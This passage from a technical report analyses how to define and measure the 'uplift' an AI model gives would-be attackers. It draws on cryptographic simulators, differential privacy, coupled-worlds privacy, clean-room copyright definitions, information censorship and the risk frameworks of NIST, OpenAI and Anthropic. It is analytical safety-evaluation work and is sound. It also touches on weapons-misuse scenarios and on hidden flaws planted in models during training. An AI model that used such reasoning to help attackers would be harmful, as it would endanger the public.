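Adding the locksmith to the baseline makes the definition easier to meet, because a locksmith can replace *M*, but adding the laboratory makes it harder, because the adversary can combine it with *M*. X-ray images are useful mainly to someone who knows which parts to send and how to read the results, and *M* explains both. An evaluation that leaves laboratories out of *B* may therefore understate uplift. CSIS makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. An AI can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it may do more for a state that already has scientists and industrial plant than for an ordinary person.

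The main question about the library is how long the stand-in may search it. If the method is in an old trade journal, a person with enough weeks will find it, so the 24-point gap depends on the time allowed.

A hired expert may require more than payment. A careful locksmith, for example, will ask for proof that the customer owns the safe. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for AI developers, lists customer and order screening among the obstacles to making chemical and biological weapons. NIST also suggests that developers help contract laboratories to recognise worrying requests. Someone with a harmful plan may be unable to buy a service that any honest customer can buy, so *B* should contain what that person could actually obtain. Those resources will differ between a funded violent group, a lone scientist with a doctorate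 and an amateur, all of whom are among NIST's example attackers.

The AI models differ in whether anyone can withdraw access to them. A rival company can tighten its filters or ban a user, and a company can retire its own older model. But once people have downloaded a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer can do very little to recall them.

### Marginal risk

Policy documents usually discuss the choice of baseline under the name *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models whose weights anyone can download. They argued that researchers should compare the risk from these models with the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. For several kinds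 of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that the existing research was not good enough to make the comparison.

NIST's January 2025 draft guidelines apply only to this additional risk. Under them, developers should account for the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models, and update their estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes since the previous draft. No final version appears to have followed.

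NIST also suggests a test for developers who can't run laboratory trials. They compare their model with a widely used one whose risks are better understood, and may conclude that the risk is manageable if their model does much worse on related questions. But in NIST's example, the widely used model has already given people uplift in the laboratory. The comparison shows only that the developer's model is less helpful than one known to help, which is little evidence of how either model compares with a library.

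### What the companies compare themselves with

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. The company still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate framework on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI judges how much a model helps novices by comparing it with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

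Under a different clause of its framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

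OpenAI therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a moving one to decide whether it can relax the safeguards. The condition about overall risk is a test for uplift, with the rival's system included in *B*. If attackers can already get the safe-opening method from the rival, OpenAI can argue that giving them the same method adds almost nothing.

In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer argue convincingly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" through its products or stolen weights. This is close to the candidate definition, with "significantly" in place of ε. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

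But Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. So a comparison with rivals can also make a company's safeguards stricter. But GovAI's initial reaction to the policy was rather negative.

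Google's 2024 framework, since revised, was much less specific. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes its threshold for models that could help a non-expert cause severe harm "compared to other means". Any row of the table could be the "other means". Karnofsky considered such language ambiguous and proposed attaching a demanding test to each threshold, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He also quotes an early version of Anthropic's policy, which measured the increase in risk against "today's baseline", such as search engines and textbooks.

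People disagree about rival services partly because they are asking two different questions. Suppose that 5 per cent of people can open the safe with no AI, 35 per cent with either of two services, and 36 per cent with both. If one company withdraws its service, the success rate falls by one percentage point, but if both withdraw, it falls by 31. Rival services belong in *B* when a company wants to know what its own release will change, but not when a government wants to know what the industry has changed, because a government could restrict both services.

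A company can publish estimates of both a model's absolute risk and the risk it adds to that from competitors' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes Anthropic's new risk reports as an attempt to be candid about models that are dangerous in absolute terms, even if the risk they add is small.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A moving baseline includes whatever is available when a new model comes out, including the previous generation of models. Each release can then pass the definition while the total keeps rising. Write *p*₀ for the success rate before the first release and *p*ₖ for the rate after release *k*. If each release passes with a gap of at most ε, then *p*ₖ ≤ *p*ₖ₋₁ + ε, and after ten releases

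*p*₁₀ ≤ *p*₀ + 10ε

With ε at 1 percentage point, ten releases can raise the success rate by 10 points without any of them counting as uplift. This is the sampling walk from the first section in reverse, with many small steps adding up to a large difference. Cryptographers can take many steps because they make each one negligible, which an ε of 1 percentage point is not.

The resource overhead grows even faster because it multiplies with each release. Suppose *c* is 2. The stand-in for someone with the tenth release may use the ninth and take twice as long. The stand-in for someone with the ninth may use the eighth and take twice as long again. After ten releases, the permitted overhead relative to the original baseline is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A project that used to take two years could then take about 17 hours, even though every release was counted as harmless.

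A developer could divide a total allowance among its releases. If it accepts a total of 1 point over ten releases, each may add 0.1 points. But nobody knows how many releases there will be, and competitors' releases use up the same allowance.

Fixing the baseline at a date avoids this problem, because every release faces the same comparison and gains from earlier releases never become part of *B*. This is the argument for OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Anthropic's baseline of 2023 models. But the comparison becomes less relevant every year. A 2026 model that gives attackers nothing beyond what they can already download may still fail the test badly when compared with 2021 tools, even though withdrawing it would prevent no attacks.

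An old baseline can also give the stand-in options that today's attacker lacks. For example, a supplier may have sold materials to anyone in 2021 but now check its customers. Testers would also struggle to recreate an earlier year, because their participants may have learned techniques from recent chatbots and current search results include AI-written text.

The argument for a moving baseline is that it measures what releasing a model will change. NIST takes this approach when it includes existing models, as does CSIS when it asks what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. A moving baseline also matters to developers of downloadable models, who can point out that restricting their model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public.

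Such a baseline can move quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the leading American companies often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A closed model that clearly gives uplift in January might pass the no-uplift test by May because a downloadable model has caught up.

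But the capability is not "available anyway" until the downloadable model arrives. Suppose that takes four months, that 30 people a month attempt an attack during that time, and that the closed model raises each one's chance of success by 8 percentage points. That is 120 attempts and about ten additional successes. The average lag between closed and downloadable models may also be a poor guide to the lag for any particular dangerous skill. And if every developer releases a capability because it expects others to do so soon, those releases help make the prediction true.

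For decisions about a single release, the best baseline is probably a moving one that leaves out all of the developer's own models. A developer can't recall a downloaded model that somebody else released, but it can withdraw its own older services, so it should not be able to use them to justify new ones. This rule stops one developer from adding a large uplift through a series of small releases, but two developers could still do so by alternating releases. To detect that, somebody also has to track the total uplift since a fixed date.

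### Saved time as uplift

The resource overhead *c* limits how much more of a resource the stand-in may use than the adversary. Cryptographers usually allow a large overhead. A simulator may take *n*⁶ steps to match an adversary that takes *n*², because both are polynomials. At *n* = 128 and a million steps a second, the adversary needs about a sixtieth of a second and the simulator about 51 days. For encryption, this gap is often acceptable because breaking the cipher would take far longer than either.

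With misuse, the time saved may be the whole uplift. Suppose somebody can finish a harmful project in two weeks with *M* and in two years without it. The ratio is 52, so *M* passes if *c* is 100 and fails if *c* is 10. The time saved would matter most to a security team that needs a few months to stop the project, because the team could stop it if it took two years but not if it took two weeks.

Much of the difference would appear in the success rates if the test allowed for projects that end early. Suppose that each month a person has a 5 per cent chance of giving up, running out of money or getting caught, and that anyone who keeps going succeeds. About 97 per cent of people would finish a two-week project, but only 29 per cent would finish a two-year one, so the time saved would appear as a gap of 68 percentage points. NIST notes that a model's help can also make a complex process seem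 more manageable, which could keep people from giving up or persuade them to start.

Speed also allows more attempts. If each attempt takes two weeks and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, a person can make 52 attempts in two years and has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Without *M*, the same two years might allow only one attempt, with a 2 per cent chance of success. But if *c* is 52, the stand-in has 104 years, which is enough for 52 attempts as well. No real attacker has that long, so a limit on the ratio also needs an absolute deadline.

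NIST recommends that trials use the time an attacker would realistically have. Researchers who have to compress a several-week project into a few hours should make the task smaller or allow proportionally more time. NIST also recommends measuring changes in completion speed, along with success rates and participants' confidence and motivation.

### Tighter limits in cryptography

Cryptographers have stricter definitions for cases where a polynomial allowance is too loose. In his textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001), Oded Goldreich defines the *knowledge tightness* of a zero-knowledge proof, which concerns how much harder a verifier would have to work without the prover. For a statement *x*, a proof has knowledge tightness *t* if every efficient verifier has a simulator for which

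(simulator's expected time − *p*(length of *x*)) / verifier's time ≤ *t*(length of *x*)

once *x* is long enough. Here *p* is a polynomial that must be the same for all verifiers. It provides a fixed allowance for the simulator's overheads, and *t* limits how its remaining time compares with the verifier's.

In the protocol for isomorphic graphs, the simulator needs two attempts a round on average, so the tightness is about 2. The simple simulator for three-colouring needs about 500 attempts a round for a graph with 500 lines. A better one puts a random colour in every envelope. Whichever line the verifier picks, the colours at its two ends differ about two times in three, so this simulator needs only about one and a half attempts a round. A slow simulator therefore doesn't prove that the prover saved the verifier much time, because a faster one may exist. Likewise, a stand-in who takes two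 years doesn't prove that *M* saved two years, if a better-organised one could have finished in six months.

For misuse, the fixed allowance is useful too. If an AI answers a question in a minute and a trip to the library takes four hours, the stand-in needs 240 times as long. That would be alarming for a two-year project in which every step had the same ratio, but nobody should call one lost afternoon a serious uplift. The overhead could therefore have two parts:

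simulator's cost ≤ *c* × adversary's cost + *a*

where *a* is an allowance for small delays. It has to apply to the project as a whole, because a separate afternoon for each of 500 questions would come to more than a year.

Silvio Micali and Rafael Pass went further in 2006 with *precise zero-knowledge*. Ordinary definitions let the simulator's running time depend on the longest time the verifier might take, even if the verifier usually stops much sooner. Under the precise version, if the verifier took *t* steps in a particular conversation, a simulator that produces that conversation may take at most *p*(*n*, *t*) steps, where *p* is a specified function that might be a small multiple of *t* plus a fixed allowance. Micali and Pass built protocols that meet this standard.

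A definition based on average time can miss uplift for most people. Suppose that nine out of ten people finish a project in one week with *M*, while the tenth takes 91 weeks, so the average is ten weeks. If a stand-in always takes 20 weeks, it takes twice the average, and *M* passes with *c* = 2. Under a precise definition, we would compare the stand-in's time with each person's and find that *M* saved nine of them 19 weeks each.

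Applying this to people is again an argument by analogy, because nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken without the AI. Researchers could still compare the fastest tenth of participants in each group, not only the averages.

Anthropic already puts numbers on speed for a different risk, the automation of AI research. It would consider its threshold met if AI progress in one year matched what would otherwise take two, automation was a plausible cause, and the acceleration seemed likely to continue. It would also consider it met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. An equally explicit figure for weapons would make claims about marginal risk much easier to check.

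### Money, accomplices and detection

We can use a single value of *c* only if we can add up everything an attacker spends. For some resources, money is a reasonable common unit. If an expert charges $200 an hour and *M* replaces 50 hours of advice, the attacker saves $10,000. Karnofsky proposes a threshold of this sort for persuasion, based on how many people change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent.

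But money can't always replace time or people. A well-funded organisation might pay five specialists to finish in three weeks what one person with *M* finishes in two, but a lone attacker can't hire those specialists. If we convert all resources into dollars, we might find that *M* saves the organisation little and wrongly conclude the same for the lone attacker.

The overhead therefore needs separate limits for calendar time, money and people. We might allow the stand-in twice the time, three times the money and no additional people. If *A* needs two weeks, $1,000 and one person, *S* may use up to four weeks and $3,000 but must work alone. A method that needs five specialists doesn't count, even if it is faster. The limits can differ for an organisation, which can hire staff more easily.

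Accomplices also create a risk of exposure, which their monetary cost doesn't measure. NIST points out that a model's assistance can reduce the need for collaborators. Suppose that each accomplice has an independent 10 per cent chance of going to the police. A plan with six accomplices stays secret 53 per cent of the time, and a plan with one does so 90 per cent of the time. If *M* can do the work of the other five, it raises the chance of secrecy by 37 percentage points, even if the accomplices would have worked for nothing.

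CSIS lists concealment alongside speed, scale, reliability and expertise as something an AI can change. Its example is a state nuclear programme, where AI combined with advanced manufacturing could in theory make some of the work less visible to inspectors. Help with concealment belongs in the test of success, not in *c*. If the task is to complete the project before anyone stops it, a stand-in who gets caught has failed, even if they spent little time or money.

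## Which weaker definitions can be met, and what do they say about misuse?

The candidate definition has to hold for every *z*, including contrived ones, no matter which resources the baseline contains. Computer scientists faced the same difficulty after Dwork and Naor's theorem ruled out Dalenius's goal for databases. They kept the comparison of two worlds but weakened it, either by giving the simulator more information or by limiting which adversaries the guarantee covers. Useful systems can meet these weaker definitions. Most of these definitions concern privacy or copyright, so applying them to misuse is again an argument by analogy. The exception is information censorship, which Glukhov and colleagues devised for AI misuse.

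### Differential privacy and the effect of one document

Terry Gross can't keep her height private by staying out of the database, so Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry set a more modest goal, which is to limit how much difference any one person's record makes. A mechanism *K* gives differential privacy if, for any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ by one person's record, and for every set *W* of possible outputs,

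Pr[*K*(*D*₁) is in *W*] ≤ e^λ × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) is in *W*]

The privacy literature writes ε for λ, but this report uses ε for the success gap. With λ = 0.1, e^λ is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, and would reject her 10 per cent of the time if her record were missing. With her record included, it would reject her at most about 11 per cent of the time. The insurer may still reject her because of a general fact in the data, but she could not have prevented that by withholding her record.

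Differential privacy also has a simulator. Gehrke, Lui and Pass (2011) write in *Towards Privacy for Social Networks* that an adversary learns about a person only what someone who knew every other record in the database could also work out. The simulator makes up a record for the missing person, adds it to the others and runs the mechanism on the result.

For an AI, the records would be training documents. The simulator would have every document except one, and could train an almost identical AI on them. The comparison is therefore between two AIs, whereas uplift is the difference between having an AI and not having one.

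Developers can already train models this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model trained entirely with differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much the model can leak about any single data point, which would be valuable if a dangerous recipe appeared in only one document. Suppose a model trained without that document would print the recipe one time in a million. With λ = 0.1, a model trained on the document would print it at most 1.105 times in a million.

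The guarantee weakens quickly when the same information appears in many documents. For a group of *c* documents, the factor is e^(λ*c*), which is about 2.7 for ten documents and 22,000 for a hundred. In the example, if a recipe appears in a hundred documents, the model could output it up to 2 per cent of the time, and for 140 documents the formula sets no limit. Dwork and Naor expected this, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups.

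Gehrke and colleagues give the example of a social network made up of close-knit groups of 200 people. In each group, at least 80 per cent of members support the same party, either the Democrats or the Republicans. The network publishes the share of Democrats in each group, with random noise of about 5 percentage points. One person can change a group's share by only half a point, so the published figures are differentially private with λ = 0.1. But anyone who knows which group a person belongs to can use these figures to guess that person's party correctly almost 80 per cent of the time.

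Suppose 200 published papers report which of two settings works on a machine, and at least 80 per cent of them give the right one. An AI trained on these papers can tell everyone the right setting and still satisfy differential privacy, because no single paper has much effect on its answer. If not knowing the setting is the only thing holding back a dangerous project, the AI gives substantial uplift.

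### Zero-knowledge privacy and permitted knowledge

Gehrke and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, *zero-knowledge privacy*, in which the simulator receives only "aggregate information" about the database. Someone first specifies which kinds of summary are acceptable to release. A mechanism is private relative to these if, for some acceptable summary *T*, every adversary *A* has a simulator *S* that produces nearly the same outputs. *A* has background information *z* and can query the mechanism. *S* has *z*, the number of records, and the summary *T* of the database with the target person's record blanked out. For every database, *z*, target and set of outputs, the probability that *A*'s output falls in the set must be within a factor of e^λ of the probability that *S*'s does.

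In the main version, the summary consists of *k* records chosen at random, or anything calculated from them. If *k* is 0, the simulator has no data, and again only a useless database can meet the definition. If *k* equals the total number of records, the definition is essentially differential privacy. Values in between give a definition that is stricter than differential privacy but that useful databases can still satisfy.

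Suppose the social network has a million members and *k* is 1,000. The random sample then includes nobody from about four-fifths of the groups. The simulator has no information about the politics of those groups, but the published figures cover all of them, so the network fails the definition.

Gehrke and colleagues proved that a database can accurately release exactly those statistics that someone could estimate from the permitted summary. An average qualifies because a random sample gives a good estimate of it, but privacy makes the released figure less accurate. For the average of a million numbers between 0 and 1, with λ = 1, differential privacy requires noise of only about 0.000001. For zero-knowledge privacy with *k* = 1,000, the general method adds noise of about 0.1. A more accurate method draws 1,000 records and applies differential privacy to them, with a typical error of less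 than 0.02.

This definition avoids the impossibility result because the simulator can use the summary to decode the adversary's note. In the height example, *S* estimates the average height of Lithuanian women from the sample and subtracts two inches. Both the adversary and the simulator learn roughly how tall Gross is, so the adversary has no advantage over the simulator, even though her height is no longer private.

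To adapt this to misuse, we could give the stand-in the baseline resources *B* and a body of permitted knowledge *P*. An AI would pass if nobody could do more harm with it than with *B* and *P*. In the payroll example, *P* might include the repaired program. The stand-in could then calculate the wage bill, decode the note and open the safe. The AI passes because the safe can be opened with or without it. Passing therefore means only that the AI adds nothing to *P*, and somebody still has to decide whether the harm people can do with *P* is acceptable.

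*P* is hard to define for science. If we copied the database version, *P* would be a random sample of the literature. Suppose the sample contains 10,000 of a million papers. A fact found in 1,000 papers would almost certainly be in the sample, but a fact found in only five would have about a 5 per cent chance of being there. An AI could then teach widely published facts without giving uplift, but would give uplift if it supplied rare ones.

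How often a fact appears in print is a poor guide to how easily people can find it or how dangerous it is. A fact may appear on only one web page and still be the first result of an obvious search. Another may appear in thousands of specialist papers and be out of a novice's reach. The contents of standard textbooks would be easier to list, but textbook writers choose them to teach students, not to separate safe knowledge from dangerous.

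Gehrke and colleagues say the choice of summary depends on the context, but advise that the summary should depend very little on any one person or the people closely connected to them. This works for a social network because each record is about a person. A scientific fact isn't about anyone in particular, so the advice doesn't help us choose a summary of scientific knowledge.

Gehrke and colleagues' definition also gives the simulator unlimited computing power. Given the laws of physics, such a simulator could in principle calculate how any chemical reaction will go, so almost any AI that taught chemistry would meet the definition. Gehrke and colleagues note that their results still hold, with minor changes, if the simulator has to be efficient. A definition for misuse would need that restriction, preferably expressed through the resource overhead *c*.

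The guarantees add up when mechanisms are combined. If a simulator can match one mechanism with *k*₁ random records and another with *k*₂, then *k*₁ + *k*₂ records are enough for both together, and the two values of λ also add. If we could match each of ten AI releases with 1,000 random papers, we could match all ten with 10,000. The growing sample would show how much the releases had added in total, which a moving baseline hides.

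### Coupled-worlds privacy and realistic backgrounds

Publishing the exact average income of Facebook's users would violate differential privacy, because someone who knew every other user's income could work out the remaining user's. But nobody knows the incomes of millions of strangers, so *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) requires protection only against adversaries with plausible background information.

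Their definition requires someone to choose a class of probability distributions and a list of what to protect. Each distribution describes how the data and the adversary's background information might have arisen. Each sensitive item on the list comes with a "scrubbed" version of the data that the simulator may see. To protect one person's record, for example, the scrubbed version might contain everyone else's. A mechanism meets the definition if a single simulator, given only the scrubbed data, produces nearly the same outputs as the mechanism for every distribution in the class, every value of the sensitive item and every possible background.

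Bassily and colleagues proved that some statistics can meet this standard without added noise. An exact total qualifies if the entries are independent and each can fall anywhere in the same bounded range with at least some minimum probability. The allowance for failure shrinks exponentially with the number of entries the adversary doesn't know. If an adversary knows 400,000 of a million incomes, their uncertainty about the rest still hides the income they want.

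For misuse, restricting the class of backgrounds amounts to the earlier compromise of covering only stated groups, and it excludes the contrived note. Coupled-worlds privacy also involves choosing what data to scrub, and the scrubbed portion can be much larger than the item it protects. In an example from Bassily and colleagues, the sensitive item is one student's record, but the scrubbed data omit the student's entire school.

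An AI developer could similarly compare its model with one trained without any documents about a dangerous technique. This avoids the weakness of differential privacy in the example of the 200 papers, because the comparison model would be trained on none of them. But the comparison model might still derive the technique from general chemistry. The two models would then give similar answers, and the developer's model would pass even though both teach the technique. The comparison can miss uplift, which depends on what the model adds to a person's abilities, because it measures only what the omitted documents added to the model.

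The problem of the hard-wired simulator also returns unless the class of distributions includes worlds in which the omitted documents have different contents. Such worlds are easy to describe for people's incomes, but for chemistry they raise the same difficulty as drawing its laws at random.

Bassily and colleagues show that a guarantee against a well-informed adversary also covers anyone who knows only part of what that adversary knows. A statistical agency can therefore test against only the best-informed realistic adversary. This shortcut doesn't work for the candidate definition. When the AI prints a recipe, a chemist who already knows it gains nothing, but a novice may learn all of it. The two definitions differ because the coupled-worlds simulator never receives the background information but has to convince someone who has it, whereas the stand-in for the chemist starts with the chemist's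 knowledge. Evaluators therefore have to test novices and experts separately.

Coupled-worlds guarantees don't necessarily hold after repeated releases. Suppose a company publishes its exact total wage bill for March and again for April, and the only change is that Bob has left. Each total hides Bob's wage among everyone else's, but the difference between them is his wage. Bassily and colleagues prove that two releases are safe together if each is still private against someone who already has the other, or a simulated version of it. An AI developer would therefore have to add the answers of earlier models to the list of backgrounds each time it released a new model.

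There is little practical experience to draw on. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis that compares many variants of differential privacy, found no evidence that anyone used zero-knowledge or coupled-worlds privacy outside theoretical papers.

### Clean rooms and careful users

Cohen wrote his copyright definition in response to near access-freeness. Unlike the privacy definitions, it covers only users who behave well. If their chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, their chance of copying in reality is at most κ.

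Cohen proved that differential privacy can provide this protection if the training data are "golden", meaning that no more than one item in the data derives from any one copyrighted work. A golden dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. To create the clean room for a work, we therefore have to remove at most one item. By differential privacy, the chance of copying that work in reality is at most e^λ times the chance in the clean room. Adding up the risks for all *N* works that the dataset draws on gives

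κ = (e^λ × *N* + 1) × β

where the additional β covers works that the dataset doesn't draw on. (This is the simplest case. The full theorem has a further term for a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails.)

With λ = 5 and *N* = 200,000, the chance of copying can be about 30 million times as high as in the clean room. The writer of the wedding toast accepts a one-in-ten risk, so β can be at most about three in a billion. Cohen's figure for this user is about one in a million, which is too high for his formula to guarantee anything. He conjectures that conscientious users can achieve a β somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion, so the toast writer may barely be able to meet the limit. Stephen King, who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk, would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below that range, and Cohen advises users in such cases to write without the model.

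The definition can't restrain malicious users because its guarantee covers only users Cohen counts as blameless. A blameless user is one who wouldn't copy in the clean room whatever background information they had, even a copy of the work itself. A careful children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can still write an original story, but a plagiarist would copy the book and so isn't covered. Cohen accepts this because malicious users can always get a model to reproduce a work, for example by typing it in and asking the model to print it.

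Now suppose we replace copying with building a weapon. A capable and determined attacker would succeed if their background information included a working recipe, so they don't count as blameless. The definition then sets no limit on how much the AI may help them, even if they have no recipe and could get one only from the AI. It therefore exempts every such attacker, not just the competent groups that start above β.

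A clean-room guarantee protects only people who would avoid the harm even if they knew how to cause it. For example, it could limit the chance that an AI leads a student to produce a toxic gas by accident while cleaning a laboratory bench. That would be worth having, but it is unrelated to uplift for attackers.

We could change the definition to judge attackers by the background they actually have. It would then cover an attacker who has no recipe and only a tiny chance of success in the clean room. Cohen's proof would still work for that attacker, but only if each recipe appeared in at most one training document. Real training data don't meet this condition, because scientists repeat and build on one another's methods. Even for copyright, Cohen calls it "hopeless" to assemble a golden dataset large enough to pre-train a general-purpose model. He considers tens of thousands of items feasible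 but expensive, which may be enough to adapt an existing model to a narrow task.

Work on copyright has already led to one method for AI safety. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which was inspired by the algorithm of Vyas, Kakade and Barak, combines several models so that one unsafe model can't corrupt the result. Suppose four models would each produce a certain harmful text one time in 100,000 and a fifth would produce it half the time. Picking a model at random for each request would produce the text about 10 per cent of the time, but the median of the five probabilities is still one in 100,000. The paper uses the median to explain the idea, then gives an efficient algorithm that either produces an output or declines to answer, with a risk comparable to that of the safest models in the group.

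The comparison world here contains the safest available models, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how safe they are. If all five models would readily explain a dangerous technique, combining them doesn't prevent that. The method also gives no answer when the safe models agree too little on what they would say. It is best suited to a fault in one model that the others don't share, such as a hidden flaw from training.

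### Information censorship and a person's prior beliefs

Glukhov and colleagues compare what a questioner believes after using the AI with what the same questioner believed before. This comparison has no simulator into which an answer could be hard-wired. It starts from the questioner's own beliefs, and a person who doesn't know an answer has no more confidence in it than a guess warrants. The approach also counts general truths as leakage, although differential privacy and coupled-worlds privacy deliberately leave them unprotected.

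If *p* is the questioner's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the AI, and *q* is their confidence afterward, the leakage in bits is

*q* × log₂(*q* / *p*)

| Confidence before (*p*) | Confidence after (*q*) | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

A questioner with four equally likely options has a confidence of 0.25 in each. If the AI raises their confidence in the correct one to 0.9, the ratio is 3.6, its base-2 logarithm is about 1.85, and 0.9 times that is 1.66 bits.

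An AI satisfies *information censorship* if the expected leakage, averaged over its possible answers, stays below a fixed limit. This must hold even for the worst choice of questions and the worst starting beliefs in a stated collection.

Because the limit applies to an average, a small allowance can permit a large leak to a small share of people. The AI can stay within an allowance of 0.1 bits by giving 5 per cent of questioners the complete answer, which contains 2 bits, and the rest nothing. If 10,000 attackers ask, about 500 get the answer.

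### Many questions

Answers that are each permissible can still leak information together, so Glukhov and colleagues also give a bound for *k* questions. If the AI stays within the allowance on each question, the total leakage is at most *k* times the allowance plus terms that measure how the answers depend on one another. These terms are zero if the answers are independent given the questioner's prior beliefs.

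The one-time pad shows why the additional terms are necessary. If one answer is the random pad and another is the secret with the pad added, each alone reveals nothing about the secret, but both together reveal it. The leakage per question is zero, so the terms for dependence account for the entire leak.

The bound assumes that the AI can't take earlier questions into account, since a person can start a new conversation for each one. A provider that tracked users across conversations might do better, but people can open several accounts or share answers.

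To show that an AI could meet the definition, Glukhov and colleagues adapted *randomised response*, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The AI gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply. The value of *t* is the allowance divided by the most any single question could leak, capped at 1. With an allowance of 0.1 bits and a worst-case leakage of 2 bits, the AI gives its real answer 5 per cent of the time.

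Keeping the total leakage below 0.1 bits over 20 independent questions limits each question to 0.005 bits. The AI then answers one question in 400, so someone who asks all 20 has about a 5 per cent chance of getting any answer.

The method works because the AI decides at random whether to answer. If it returned an empty reply only when its answer would be dangerous, the questioner would learn from an empty reply that the answer was dangerous. For the same reason, the mathematical guarantee holds only if the questioner can learn nothing about the forbidden answer from the harmless replies.

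### The cost in usefulness

An empty reply is also useless to an honest user. Glukhov and colleagues prove that wherever the provider applies randomised response, it multiplies the AI's expected usefulness by *t*. Honest users would keep 5 per cent of the benefit in one of the examples above and 0.25 per cent in the other.

A stricter limit on harm makes this worse. Suppose the limit is the earlier success gap of 1 in 10,000, and that anyone who gets the forbidden answer succeeds and nobody else does. The AI could then answer only one attacker in 10,000. If it can't tell attackers from other users, it could also answer only one honest user in 10,000, which is hardly different from refusing every request.

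Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every possible method of information censorship, not only randomised response. It concerns an honest user who wants to learn about some topic. The amount they can learn from a reply is at most

allowance + *U* + *V*

*U* measures how uncertain someone with an attacker's beliefs about a forbidden question would still be about the user's topic. *V* measures how much the reply increases the attacker's confidence in permitted answers to that question. The limit uses the forbidden question and attacker that make *U* + *V* smallest.

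Suppose a vaccine researcher needs exactly the same fact as an attacker and starts out just as uncertain. *U* is then zero, and a reply that points to the fact doesn't make the attacker more confident in any permitted answer, so *V* isn't positive either. With an allowance of 0.1 bits, the researcher can learn at most a tenth as much as the result of a fair coin toss would reveal, whatever method the provider uses. If a baker asks about bread instead, an attacker's beliefs about weapons reveal almost nothing about the answer, so *U* is large and the theorem doesn't rule out useful replies.

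A provider could therefore try to censor only questions about dangerous subjects. This wouldn't affect the baker, but the vaccine researcher would still lose nearly everything. The provider would also have to recognise which questions contribute to a dangerous answer, and a question that leaks nothing by itself may leak something when combined with others.

### Comparing with what a person could have found

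An estimate of uplift should compare the questioner's belief after using the AI with what they could have learned without it, but the formula compares it with their prior belief. Someone who starts with a confidence of 0.25 might reach 0.85 after an afternoon in a library. If the AI raises their confidence to 0.9, the formula attributes all 1.66 bits to the AI, although the library would have provided most of them. An AI that repeats an encyclopedia could therefore fail information censorship while satisfying the candidate definition.

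We could correct this by replacing *p* with the confidence the same person would have reached with the baseline resources and at most *c* times the effort. In the example, *p* would be 0.85, and the leakage would fall to 0.07 bits. This extends Glukhov and colleagues' definition, and their theorems may not carry over to the extended version.

The corrected formula would still not measure whether the person can act on the answer, which only a comparison of completed tasks can do. The correction also requires the stand-in again, because somebody has to work out what the person would have found without the AI.

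## When can the simulator be written down?

Anyone can write a simulator for some AI services in a few lines, but nobody knows how to write one for a general chatbot. The difference depends mainly on how much of a service's output someone could produce without it.

### Refusals and public passages

The simulator for a service that refuses every request only has to print the refusal. If the service answers some requests, the simulator also has to match those answers, which is the hard part.

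Suppose instead that a service searches a public collection of a million passages and returns the ten that best match a question. If the search program is public too, the stand-in can download both and get the same ten passages. The success gap is then zero, and the only extra work is the download.

The stand-in needs more time if the company keeps its search program secret. With an ordinary keyword search, it might have to read 500 passages to find the ten useful ones. At two minutes each, that takes nearly 17 hours, compared with 20 minutes for someone who receives only the ten, so *c* would have to be 50. Without any search program, reading the whole collection would take almost 17 years of full-time work. The service could therefore make an otherwise hopeless project feasible, even though all the passages are public.

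A secret search program can also add information that isn't in the collection. Ten passages can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to convey 21 bits, and a single bit may be all a stalled project needs. The simple simulator therefore works only if the rule for choosing and ordering passages is public.

### A secret in the prompt

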